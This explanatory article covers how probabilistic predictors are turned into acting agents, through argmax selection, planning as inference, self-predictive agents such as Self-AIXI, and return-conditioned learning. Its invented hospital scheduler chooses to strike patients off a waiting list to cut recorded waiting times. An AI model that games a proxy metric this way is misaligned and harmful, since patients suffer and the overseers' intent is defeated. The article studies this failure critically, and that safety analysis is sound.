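# Planning with a Probabilistic Predictor: How Forecasts Become Actions and What Goes Wrong

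## What it means to plan with a predictor

Planning with a probabilistic predictor means building an artificial agent from a model that only estimates probabilities. Given a situation and a statement, the model returns the probability that the statement is true. An ordinary computer program queries the model, compares the results, chooses an action and carries it out. Combining the model with this program produces a system that pursues a goal, much as a weather forecast becomes a plan once a shipping company has a rule for which departures to cancel.

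The design interests AI safety researchers because it seems to split a hard problem into two parts. If one part holds knowledge of the world and the other pursues goals, people can check the first for honesty and keep the second short enough to read. But an agent of this kind can do serious harm even when every probability it relied on was right. Explaining how requires a few terms and a numerical example.

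### The parts

A *predictor* takes a context and a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write this probability as Q(y | x), where x is the context and y is the statement. They allow only statements with a definite truth value. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, as does the claim that a certain person said hello, but "Hello!" by itself does not. Their predictor is also stateless, meaning that each answer depends only on the current question.

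The predictor's target is the *posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a prior (a set of starting probabilities) and the data. In symbols, P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n), where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations. Accounts of the world that explain the data well gain weight, and the others lose it. The posterior probability of a statement is the weighted average of its probability under each account. This is the best summary of the evidence, though it can still differ from the truth.

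A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) writes it as π(a | h), where h is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The *base policy*, p(a), is the distribution of actions that the predictor expects before anyone imposes a goal, and it usually comes from human behaviour in the training data. For example, if a predictor has been trained on many hospital records, its forecast of what an administrator will do on an ordinary Monday is a base policy.

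The *goal event*, G, is the statement whose truth counts as success for the agent, and the *harm event*, H, is the statement whose truth counts as the harm to be avoided. The *scaffold* is the ordinary program that queries the predictor, selects an action and carries it out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes a system in which separate, auditable code handles all of the system's actions in the world.

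### A hospital scheduler

This example and all its figures are invented. A hospital installs a scheduler and instructs it to cut recorded waiting times. G is the statement that recorded waiting times fall, and H is the statement that patients suffer serious harm from the scheduling. The scheduler can do nothing, open an extra clinic, re-triage the waiting patients (sort them again by urgency), or remove patients from the waiting list.

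| Action (invented example) | p(a) | P(G \| do(a)) | P(H \| do(a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Extra clinic | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Re-triage | 0.099 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Strike patients off the list | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The notation do(a) marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside, so that its value carries no information about its usual causes. *Conditioning*, written P(y | a), means revising probabilities after learning that a is the case. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes a fire more likely, but switching on a smoke machine need not. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on predictors whose reports affect what they predict, points out that the two operations coincide when someone gives the predictor a hypothetical report from outside. The table uses only interventions, so the example avoids the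 problem for now.

Suppose a scaffold sampled its action from the base policy. Its chance of success would be 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.099 × 0.60 + 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.210. Its chance of harm, calculated the same way, would be about 0.0031. Striking patients off accounts for 0.0009 of that, nearly a third, even though the scaffold would choose it only once in a thousand draws on average.

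### The loop, and where the goal comes in

A working agent repeats a loop of observing, querying, selecting and acting. In the hospital, the scaffold first reads the current records and writes them into the context. It has to supply the relevant history every time, since a stateless predictor keeps none. It then asks the predictor eight questions, one about G and one about H for each of the four actions, and gets back the eight numbers in the last two columns. A selection rule uses these numbers to choose an action, and the scaffold carries it out, for example by booking rooms or editing the list. New records come in, and the loop repeats with a longer history.

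Levine sets out what happens to the agent's beliefs between one round and the next. The true state of the hospital, who is waiting and how ill they are, is hidden; the records are a noisy and incomplete trace of it. Write z for the hidden state, x_t for the observation at step t, and q_t(z) for the probability that the agent assigns to z after that observation. The update has two steps:

- Carry the old belief forward through the last action: q̄_t(z) = Σ_z′ T(z | z′, a_{t−1}) q_{t−1}(z′), where T gives the chance that action a_{t−1} turns state z′ into state z.
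- Correct it with the new observation: q_t(z) ∝ p(x_t | z) q̄_t(z), where p(x_t | z) is the chance of seeing those records if the state is z.

Neither line includes a goal. Levine adds the goal afterwards, as a separate utility function, and notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on that goal. The utility function scores whole courses of events, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected score.

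In the scheduler, too, the goal lies in the selection rule and in the statement G that somebody chose to feed into it. If the rule is to take the action with the highest P(G | do(a)), the scaffold strikes patients off the list. If the rule is to take the action with the lowest P(H | do(a)), it does nothing. It would also do nothing if a manager who wanted bad figures, perhaps to argue for a larger budget, had it take the action with the lowest P(G | do(a)). Another rule prints the table for a human reader and stops. In every case the predictor receives the same eight questions and returns the same eight numbers.

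A goal can itself be a set of probabilities, but it is still separate from the forecast. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine describes, the agent has a distribution g over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to bring them about. An animal whose g puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C treats cold as a surprise and gets out of it. If the agent used its own forecast in place of g, minimising surprise would send it to the most predictable surroundings it could find, a dark and quiet room.

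All this assumes that the numbers are only estimates. If training had rewarded the predictor for the effects of its answers, a second goal could influence the numbers, and reading the scaffold's code would not reveal it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a predictor for its answers' effects on the world.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

In one sense, a predictor is accurate if its output Q(y | x) is close to the posterior P_n(y | x). Limited computation creates a gap between the two, because exact Bayesian inference over a large space of hypotheses is usually intractable. Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident falsehoods, where the predictor returns a probability like 0.999 and the posterior probability is much lower. They prove, under their assumptions, that the chance of meeting such a query approaches zero as computation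 grows. Their accuracy results hold only in the limit, so they do not establish how fast this happens on a real machine.

Calibration on average is a looser standard. It requires, for example, that one in a hundred of all the statements to which a predictor gives probability 0.01 turn out true. In another invented case, the predictor gives a probability of 0.01 in answer to each of 1,000 questions about harm. Of these, 990 are about routine scheduling, and no harm follows. The other ten are about striking patients off, and harm follows every time. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, since harm follows in ten of the 1,000 cases, but it is useless for deciding whether to strike patients off, the one decision in which a warning mattered.

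The third meaning is truth about the world. Bengio and colleagues write P* for the unknown distribution that generates events, which they distinguish from P_n. A predictor could match the posterior exactly and still mislead because the prior was bad or the data too thin. If the hospital's records stop before a change in the rules on re-referral, the posterior will accurately summarise a system that no longer exists. The researchers use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they state that an honest predictor can be wrong. Their safety result is also relative to P_n, so it does not establish whether the data are good enough to reveal a given hazard.

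We assume that the figures in the scheduler's table are correct in this last and strictest sense. If the scheduler does harm, bad data or too little computation cannot explain it.

### From oracles to "agentic questions"

Researchers debated this arrangement well before anyone could build a capable version of it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to flawed goals, a problem that had proved harder to solve in general than expected. Restricting the system to answering questions seemed more manageable, but they still found considerable difficulties in controlling it. Its answers affect the world because people act on them.

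Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The oracles the group discussed seemed to him to be agents in a box, with drives of their own that humans hoped to contain. He preferred the model of Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data, and reports the result to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes A. He argued that when the calculation is a distinct step in the code, programmers can always choose to have the program report the result instead of acting on it.

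In a reply published later that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the group, argued that no planner can score every possible action, so it has to search, and the way it searches affects what it finds. People may also be unable to check the planner's report. For example, a planner might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and no human reader could confirm that the protein folds as predicted. Most software also acts without waiting for approval. Trading programs place their orders in microseconds because asking a person would cost more than it gained.

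Karnofsky's description of the architecture is accurate, at least for programs that meet his own condition of a separate first step, but it is less clearly reassuring. Replacing "report" with "execute" changes one line of code, and a user who always follows the top suggestion produces the same effect without changing the code. Both versions share any fault in how the program arrives at its best action.

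By 2026 the ease of turning a predictor into an agent, once an objection, had become a design principle. In an interview that year with Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio conceded that his earlier talks had dwelt on predictors as safe oracles, while the world was demanding and building agents. "Once you have this honest predictor, you can ask it agentic questions," he said, such as how probable it is that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. Wiblin recalled critics' objection that anyone could turn such an oracle into an agent by asking which action would work and then taking it. Bengio agreed that he meant to do something very like that. In his view, the danger is over-optimisation, in which a strong policy finds actions whose harm the predictor gets wrong, and his Scientist AI proposal includes a way of training against it. In July 2026 he and his colleagues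 published proofs that concern only the predictor, and they list the safety of agents built on it among the questions outside the paper's scope.

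## Choosing the action with the best predicted outcome

The most direct way to get a policy out of Bengio's agentic questions is to ask the same question about every available action and take the action with the highest answer. In symbols, the scaffold carries out

a* = argmax_a P(G | x, do(a)),

where argmax_a picks out the action a that makes the probability largest. If success comes in degrees, an expected score replaces the probability and the rest stays the same.

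In the invented hospital, this rule selects striking patients off the list, which has a 0.99 probability of success and a 0.90 probability of serious harm. Compared with sampling from the base policy, the rule makes success almost five times as likely and serious harm about 290 times as likely. The predictor could estimate the probability of harm, but the rule doesn't use that estimate, so a programmer could leave out the query to save computation. The rule also ignores how far the best action is ahead of the others. If striking patients off succeeded with probability 0.601 and re-triage with 0.600, the scaffold would still strike patients off, raising the probability of serious harm by 0.89 to raise the probability of success by 0.001.

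### Where the candidates come from

Maximisation can only pick an action that is on the list. The invented scheduler has four actions, but a real one could make thousands of changes to a database, so it needs a proposal model to suggest a manageable number of actions worth scoring. The base policy is an obvious candidate, since it already favours the actions administrators normally take.

Suppose the scaffold draws n proposals from p(a) and takes the best of them. Each draw has a probability of 0.001 of being a proposal to strike patients off, so the probability of getting at least one in n draws is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for ten draws, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The scaffold chooses this proposal whenever it is drawn, so using more computing power to draw more proposals makes the scheduler more dangerous even though the predictor is the same. The over-optimisation that Bengio described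 to 80,000 Hours plays no part, since the scheduler's figures contain no errors to exploit.

### Plans of several steps

Most goals take more than one action. For these goals, the scaffold can choose between fixed plans, in which every action is set in advance, and reactive plans, in which later actions depend on what the agent observes.

In another invented case, a backlog comes either from a shortage of rooms or from a shortage of staff, with equal probability. Booking rooms clears it with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and for hiring temporary staff the figures are the other way round. A fixed plan has to commit to one remedy and succeeds with probability 0.45 whichever it is. A reactive plan that first reads the room log, which reveals the cause, succeeds with probability 0.8. With o for the observation and the context left out, the two calculations are:

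- Fixed: max over a₁ and a₂ of Σ_o P(o | do(a₁)) P(G | do(a₁), o, do(a₂))
- Reactive: max over a₁ of Σ_o P(o | do(a₁)) [max over a₂ of P(G | do(a₁), o, do(a₂))]

The reactive value can never be lower than the value of a fixed plan, because an agent that can choose a different second action for each observation can also choose the same one every time. Reading the log doesn't itself clear any of the backlog, so it scores well only because the calculation includes the better choice it makes possible.

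The number of possibilities makes it impractical to score every plan. With 20 actions available at each of 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰ fixed plans, or about 10¹³. Scoring them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 300 years. If each action can also lead to any of five observations, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories for a reactive planner.

Tree search explores a small part of the possible futures. The common Monte Carlo version simulates hundreds of them from the present situation. At each step of a simulation, the program picks an action and draws an observation from the predictor, continuing until it reaches some horizon and records how well things went. Later simulations focus more on the branches that have done well so far. The program then carries out the best first action, observes what really happens and searches again. A proposal model can reduce the search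 further by suggesting only a few actions at each step. With three suggestions per step over ten steps, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed plans remain, but the search can't choose a good action that the proposal model fails to suggest.

An agent that searches afresh after every observation also discards most of its previous work. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues point out in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) that the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero avoid this waste by training the policy that guides their search to predict the actions the search recommends. Over time, the policy immediately proposes actions that once took a long search to find. This method worked well but had little theory behind it. It also means that the agent's predictions include its own behaviour.

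### The predictor has to predict the agent

If the scaffold asks only about a first step, the predictor has to fill in the later ones. For two steps,

P(G | x, do(a₁)) = Σ_o P(o | x, do(a₁)) Σ_a₂ π̂(a₂ | x, a₁, o) P(G | x, do(a₁), o, do(a₂)),

where π̂ is the predictor's forecast of what the agent will do next. The world decides how likely each observation is, but the agent itself decides a₂, and a predictor that has learned from human records may forecast the wrong kind of agent.

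Suppose a scaffold at a waterworks can fill a tank by opening a valve, but someone must check the gauge at the next step and close the valve in time. The job succeeds with probability 0.95 if the gauge is checked and 0.08 if it isn't. Operators in the training records checked it one time in four. Two predictors can both be right about how the valve and tank work and still give opening the valve different success probabilities. One that expects the gauge to be checked as rarely as in the records gives 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 0.3. One that expects the scaffold to follow its own plan, which always includes the check, gives 0.95.

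The difference matters because there is also a slow pump, which needs no follow-up and succeeds with probability 0.6. With the first forecast, the scaffold uses the pump, which lowers its chance of success by 0.35. The opposite error is worse. Suppose the forecast includes a check that the scaffold will skip, perhaps because its computing budget runs out. The scaffold then opens the valve with a predicted success probability of 0.95, but the actual probability is 0.08.

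The scaffold can avoid this by querying the predictor for P(G | x, do(open), do(check)), which covers the whole plan with both actions set from outside. It then doesn't need to forecast its own behavior, but it has to search through complete plans, with all the drawbacks of that search. A less demanding option is to let the predictor learn what this particular agent does.

### Improving on a predicted self

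Catt and colleagues built a theoretical agent on that idea, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent in an unknown environment. AIXI holds a weighted mixture ξ of hypotheses about the environment and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then searches through every possible course of action, and no computer can run it. Their variant, Self-AIXI, adds a second mixture ζ of hypotheses about its own policy, which it updates on its actions in the same way that it updates ξ on its observations.

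Self-AIXI then takes the action a with the highest Q(h, a). Here h is the history so far, and Q(h, a) is the total reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less, if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It does not try to optimise its later actions.

Choosing the action with the highest Q-value does at least as well as carrying on as predicted, because the value of carrying on is an average of the Q-values, V(h) = Σ_a ζ(a | h) Q(h, a), and the highest of several numbers is never below their weighted average. If ζ were the base policy of the invented hospital, the average would be 0.210 and the highest value, from striking patients off, would be 0.99. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, this step is called policy improvement.

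The chosen action then enters the history, so the next forecast of the agent's behaviour reflects it. Suppose that on some days the waterworks staff open the valve themselves and leave only the follow-up to the scaffold. Checking has a predicted success of 0.95, against 0.08 for not checking, so the scaffold checks. Suppose also that its self-model contains two hypotheses, a careless operator who checks a quarter of the time and a reliable one who always checks, with a prior of only 0.01 on the reliable one. Each check multiplies the odds of reliability by four. The predicted success of opening the valve rises from 0.30 to 0.55 after three such days and 0.77 after four. By then it is higher than the slow pump's, so the scaffold starts to open the valve itself.

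An agent can plan further ahead in this way without a longer search. Once its self-model has learned to predict an agent that looks one step ahead, looking one step ahead and then relying on that prediction amounts to planning two steps, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to agents that search k steps and rely on the self-model beyond that. Once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, the agent effectively plans 2k steps ahead.

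Meulemans and colleagues also drop the separation between the two mixtures. Their agents have one model that predicts an alternating sequence of actions and observations, so the agent is part of the world it predicts. They consider this closer to large neural networks trained on transcripts, which also predict both what an agent does and what happens to it. They note that developers of language-model agents usually treat the trained predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, and the agent then learns from past results without using any forecast of how things will change. With a single model, however, the agent's own action can count as evidence about its surroundings. Self-AIXI avoids this by keeping its beliefs about the environment separate from its beliefs about itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025)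 makes a case for Self-AIXI as a description of human planning too, since people plan their future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Catt and colleagues also claim that the separation has a safety advantage, because a person can inspect the self-model on its own. Before letting the scheduler act today, an engineer could check what the self-model predicts the scheduler will do to the waiting list next week. They add that if a black-box predictor replaces exact Bayesian inference, the agent loses both its mathematical guarantees and its guarantee of interpretability. This would apply to any version built on a present-day neural network.

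### A small test of self-prediction

The same paper includes an experiment with approximations of both agents. Both learned their environment with context tree weighting, a statistical method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols just before it. They chose actions by Monte Carlo tree search, with 500 simulations at every step. For the later part of each simulated future, the baseline used random actions, while the other agent used the actions that a second context-tree model, trained on the agent's own behaviour, predicted it would take.

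Catt and colleagues ran both for 10,000 steps in five small games and puzzles where the agent sees only part of the situation. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Environment | Random future actions | Predicted own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
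| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-model clearly helped in the first three environments and made no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. This fits the valve example. A planner that expects to act at random later will undervalue any first step that needs a competent second one. The evidence is thin because each environment had only one run, so any gap could be partly luck, and the predictors were tiny compared with language models. Catt and colleagues also say that the baseline can reach optimal performance in these tasks with more data and computing time. Self-prediction learned faster, but the experiment does not suggest that its final performance is better.

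### What the proofs assume

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and the best achievable under its beliefs shrinks to zero over time. Their proof assumes, among other things, that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the hypotheses in ζ. Researchers call this a *grain of truth* assumption. It is circular here because the policy depends on ζ, which is a mixture over a class that must contain the policy. Adding the missing policy to the class changes the mixture, which changes the policy again. The 2023 paper left open which classes satisfy this assumption.

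Two 2025 papers, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and one by Meulemans and colleagues, offer a solution based on reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about the output of programs that can themselves consult the device. Mathematicians have shown that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, though it need not indicate when it has reached that answer. A consistent self-predictor is therefore possible in theory, but engineers still have to approximate it.

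A second assumption concerns actions that the agent would not normally take. Call the agent's shortfall the difference between the best achievable value and the value of behaving as predicted. The proof needs a limit on how much larger the expected shortfall can be after the worst possible choice of action than after the agent's usual one. The ratio may be at most 1 + α, and (1 + α)γ must be less than 1, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. If the best single action then beats the predicted policy by less than β on average, the total shortfall is less than

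β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 18 times β. At α = 0.1 it is 100 times β, and just above α = 0.11 there is no bound. An agent can act almost perfectly at every step, judged by its forecast of its own behavior, and still be far from the best plan.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition would hold outside a few exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which contain every computable hypothesis and give more weight to simpler ones. This is a serious gap because theories of universal agents are usually built on such mixtures. The convergence theorem that Meulemans and colleagues prove for k-step planners also relies on the condition. They prove another result that doesn't require it, for agents whose search horizon grows without limit and whose calculations become ever more accurate, but these agents need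 the long searches that self-prediction was supposed to replace.

Even these results concern the best response to the agent's beliefs, which can differ from the best response to the world. If the waterworks staff never open the valve, the scaffold keeps using the slow pump and never produces the records that would correct its predictions about itself. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however poor, there are beliefs that make those policies look optimal and that the agents' experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may never depart from its routine because it is convinced that doing so would be catastrophic.

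The usual remedy is to make the agent experiment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call the extra assumptions in the 2023 proof ad hoc and show that they can be dropped, though the grain-of-truth assumption is still needed. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, given its own future behaviour, without simulating its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. The reward over the next H steps, called the return, is unknown until those steps have passed, so each of AIQI's models learns from returns spaced at least H steps apart. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best possible in the true environment and stays there.

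Random experiments also have drawbacks. If the invented scheduler explored with τ = 0.04, each of its four actions would have at least a 0.01 probability on every round, so it would strike patients off at least ten times as often as the base policy does, whatever its predictions were. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard of success than Kim and Lee's, and they cite a proof that agents which meet the strictest standards of this kind are certain to die. In all these proofs, an agent is judged by comparing its prospects with the best that any agent could still achieve after the history so far, so a scheduler that struck everyone off the waiting list on Monday can count as optimal from Tuesday onwards.

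## Sampling actions by conditioning on success

A scaffold can choose an action without maximisation. It adds the statement G to the context, as if the goal had already come true, and uses the predictor to forecast which action came before, rather than how likely each action is to succeed. It then draws an action at random from that forecast and carries it out. Researchers call this approach *planning as inference* because it uses the same calculation as inferring a disease from its symptoms.

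The calculation is Bayes' rule. The probability of taking action a and then succeeding equals both p(a) P(G | a) and P(G) p(a | G), so

p(a | G) = p(a) P(G | a) / P(G),

where P(G) is the chance of success under the base policy. An action becomes more likely if it succeeds more often than the average action, and less likely if it succeeds less often. The formula uses P(G | a), whereas the invented hospital's table lists P(G | do(a)). The two agree as long as nothing else influences both the administrators' choice and the result, which the example assumes for now.

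In the hospital example, the base policy's probability of success, P(G), is 0.210. Conditioning on success cuts the probability of doing nothing from 0.60 to 0.143. It raises the probability of the extra clinic from 0.30 to 0.570, of re-triage from 0.099 to 0.282, and of striking patients off from 0.001 to 0.005. The scheduler now succeeds with probability 0.41, about twice the base policy's, and causes serious harm with probability 0.0083, up from 0.0031. Maximisation gave probabilities of 0.99 for success and 0.90 for serious harm, so sampling gives up more than half of the achievable success and avoids about 99% of the harm.

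None of this protection comes from information about harm, since the scaffold never queries the predictor about H. The conditioned scheduler rarely strikes patients off, but only because administrators rarely do. If they had done it one day in ten, with the other actions reduced in proportion, the scheduler would do it about a third of the time.

### What the sampled policy maximises

Sampling in this way also turns out to be an optimisation, though not of success alone. Stating it requires a measure of how far one policy is from another. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of a policy q from the base policy p is

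KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_a q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)].

Lionel Levine explains the divergence in terms of surprise. If an observer expects actions to follow p, their surprise at seeing action a is −log p(a). The divergence is their average extra surprise when the actions follow q instead. It is zero only if the two policies are identical, and it is large if q often picks actions to which p gives almost no probability.

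Now give every candidate policy the score

J(q) = Σ_a q(a) log P(G | a) − KL(q ‖ p).

Combining the logarithms gives J(q) = Σ_a q(a) log [p(a) P(G | a) / q(a)]. By Bayes' rule, p(a) P(G | a) = P(G) p(a | G), so J(q) = log P(G) − KL(q ‖ p(· | G)). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q(a) = p(a | G), so this is the best policy.

With natural logarithms, the conditioned policy in the hospital scores −1.56. Always opening the extra clinic scores −2.12, and always re-triaging scores −2.82. Always striking patients off has the best chance of success but scores −6.92. Its base probability is one in a thousand, so always choosing it incurs a divergence penalty of log 1,000, or 6.91. A harmless action that administrators had tried equally rarely would incur the same penalty. Designers also use the divergence term deliberately as a safeguard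 and can adjust its weight.

### Conditioning more than once

Suppose engineers keep only the scheduler's successful runs, retrain the predictor on them and condition on success again. Each round's policy becomes the next round's base policy, so after k rounds the probability of each action is proportional to p(a) P(G | a)ᵏ. The same formula gives the probability that the agent chose action a, given that k independent attempts with the chosen action all succeeded. In the score J, the success term is multiplied by k, which has the same effect as dividing the divergence penalty by k.

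| Rounds (invented example) | Do nothing | Extra clinic | Re-triage | Strike off | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.0031 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.570 | 0.282 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.557 | 0.414 | 0.011 | 0.48 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.657 | 0.081 | 0.58 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.390 | 0.589 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

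The odds of striking off against re-triage start at 1 to 99. Each round multiplies them by 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, so striking off overtakes re-triage in the tenth round. With enough rounds the policy becomes the maximiser. An engineer who watched only the first two rounds would see success more than double while harm stayed below 2%, and would have little reason to expect the results in the later rows.

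An ambitious goal can have the same effect in a single round. Since P(G | a) is at most 1, conditioning once can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/P(G), and the total risk of harm can't grow by more than the same factor. In the hospital example, that limit is 4.75. But suppose G is that the waiting list will be empty tonight. Doing nothing never achieves this, the extra clinic achieves it with probability 0.0001, re-triage with 0.0002 and striking patients off with 0.99. P(G) is then about 0.001, the limit is nearly 1,000, and after one round of conditioning the sampled action is striking patients off 95% of the time. This happens because ordinary actions almost never reach the goal, so reaching it is strong evidence of an unusual action.

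### Using the ratio to guide a search

The same arithmetic can guide a search over plans of many steps. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives p(a | G) / p(a) = P(G | a) / P(G), so an action that is more common before success than in general raises the chance of success. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2020), in *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models*, built a planner called GLAMOR on this ratio. One neural network predicts a sequence of actions from a starting state and a goal state, and another predicts it from the starting state alone. GLAMOR divides the first network's probability for each action by the second's, then multiplies these ratios to rank whole sequences by their chance of reaching the goal.

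GLAMOR doesn't need rewards to learn. It treats whatever state a recorded run reached as the goal of the actions that led there, so every run provides examples. To plan, it draws candidate sequences step by step, favouring actions with high ratios, and scores them with the two networks and a discount for length. It then starts executing the highest-scoring sequence. The goals in the experiments were images, such as a particular screen in an Atari game.

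The ratios for the invented hospital are 0.24 for doing nothing, 1.9 for the extra clinic, 2.9 for re-triage and 4.7 for striking patients off. Dividing by p(a) removes the influence of ordinary behaviour, so GLAMOR is a maximiser that uses conditional forecasts to search efficiently. Paster and colleagues intended this. They point out that an earlier method, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning (GCSL), can fail to reach the best policy because it imitates the actions that preceded a goal without dividing by how common they are.

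On 14 Atari games, with three runs each, GLAMOR reached an average of 34% of its goals after 500,000 steps of experience. GCSL reached 29%, and DISCERN, which learns its own reward for reaching goals, reached 8%. On seven simulated control tasks, GLAMOR averaged 45%, GCSL 17% and DISCERN 5%. GLAMOR also plans whole sequences of actions, while GCSL predicts one action at a time, so we can't tell from these gaps how much the division contributed.

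### When the success was luck

Success depends on both the agent's actions and events it didn't control. Conditioning on success selects for both, but the agent can copy only the actions. On the hospital's successful days, every extra clinic worked by definition, but one that the scheduler opens tomorrow has a 0.40 probability of working.

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, illustrate the problem with an example. Bob and Alice want to meet at one of two bars but can't contact each other, and each goes to the first bar 55% of the time. Conditioning Alice's choice on meeting Bob raises her probability of going to the first bar to 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or 0.60, and she meets him with probability 0.51. If she always went to the first bar, that probability would be 0.55. Tolpin and Dobkin attribute the mistake to treating a future event as a present observation, as though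 Alice knew where Bob was. They found a more extreme case in an earlier algorithm for chases through a city. Applied to an Alice who wants to avoid Bob, the algorithm gives her a success probability of 1, when the best she can achieve is 0.55.

They don't regard random choice as an error in itself. If a man eats scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, they would model those probabilities as his preferences, not as a failure to find the better breakfast. This affects how to interpret a base policy. When administrators do nothing on 60% of days, the scheduler has some reason to keep the habit if they judged it best for the patients but none if they are merely overworked, and p(a) is the same in both cases.

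Luck has a stronger effect when success comes in degrees. The usual method weights each possible course of events by exp(reward), a practice that *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces back to earlier work in optimal control. Suppose the hospital has two possible schedules for surgery, again invented. The cautious one always frees one hour, for a reward of 1. The tight one leaves no slack, so it frees three hours if no emergency arrives, which has a probability of 0.25, and otherwise frees none. On average it frees only 0.75 hours. But the weights are

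- tight schedule: 0.25 × e³ + 0.75 × e⁰ = 5.77
- cautious schedule: e¹ = 2.72

If the two schedules start out equally likely, the scaffold picks the worse one 68% of the time. The weighting also makes emergencies look less likely. Among the weighted futures in which the hospital uses the tight schedule, 87% have no emergency, although the predictor puts that chance at 25%. The predictor hasn't made a mistake, since these numbers follow correctly from the weighting. The mistake is in the scaffold, which uses them to decide what to do.

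Multiplying the reward by a small number λ before exponentiating reduces the distortion. The cautious schedule has the higher weight when λ is below about 0.26. But a small λ also makes all the weights nearly equal. At λ = 0.1, the scaffold picks the cautious schedule 50.4% of the time, barely more often than it would without the rewards.

### Asking a model for a high score

The same failure affected a popular way of training agents from stored records. The designer trains a model to predict each recorded action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To use the model, the designer specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. Decision Transformer (Lili Chen and colleagues, 2021) did this with the type of network used in modern language models. *RvS* (2021) put many such methods into one framework that conditions on either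 a goal state or an average reward.

These methods use the conditioning formula with a return in place of G. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting policy as the recorded policy with each action reweighted by how often it led to the requested return, relative to the average. The return can also be a list of scores, so a user could ask for both a high reward and a good safety score.

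*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this approach can fail no matter how much data the model has. In the paper's simplest example, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or choose either of two gambles, and in the recorded data it picks each option a third of the time. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the recorded runs that earned 1, two-thirds came from the guaranteed reward and a third from winning this gamble. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will therefore take the gamble a third of the time when asked for a reward of 1, for an average reward of (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5), or −0.17.

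They also proved that, with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model, the agent can reach a requested outcome every time if and only if learning that the outcome occurred would not change the probabilities of how the environment responded to the agent's actions. This condition always holds in a deterministic environment, because repeating the actions repeats the result. Most benchmarks at the time were deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

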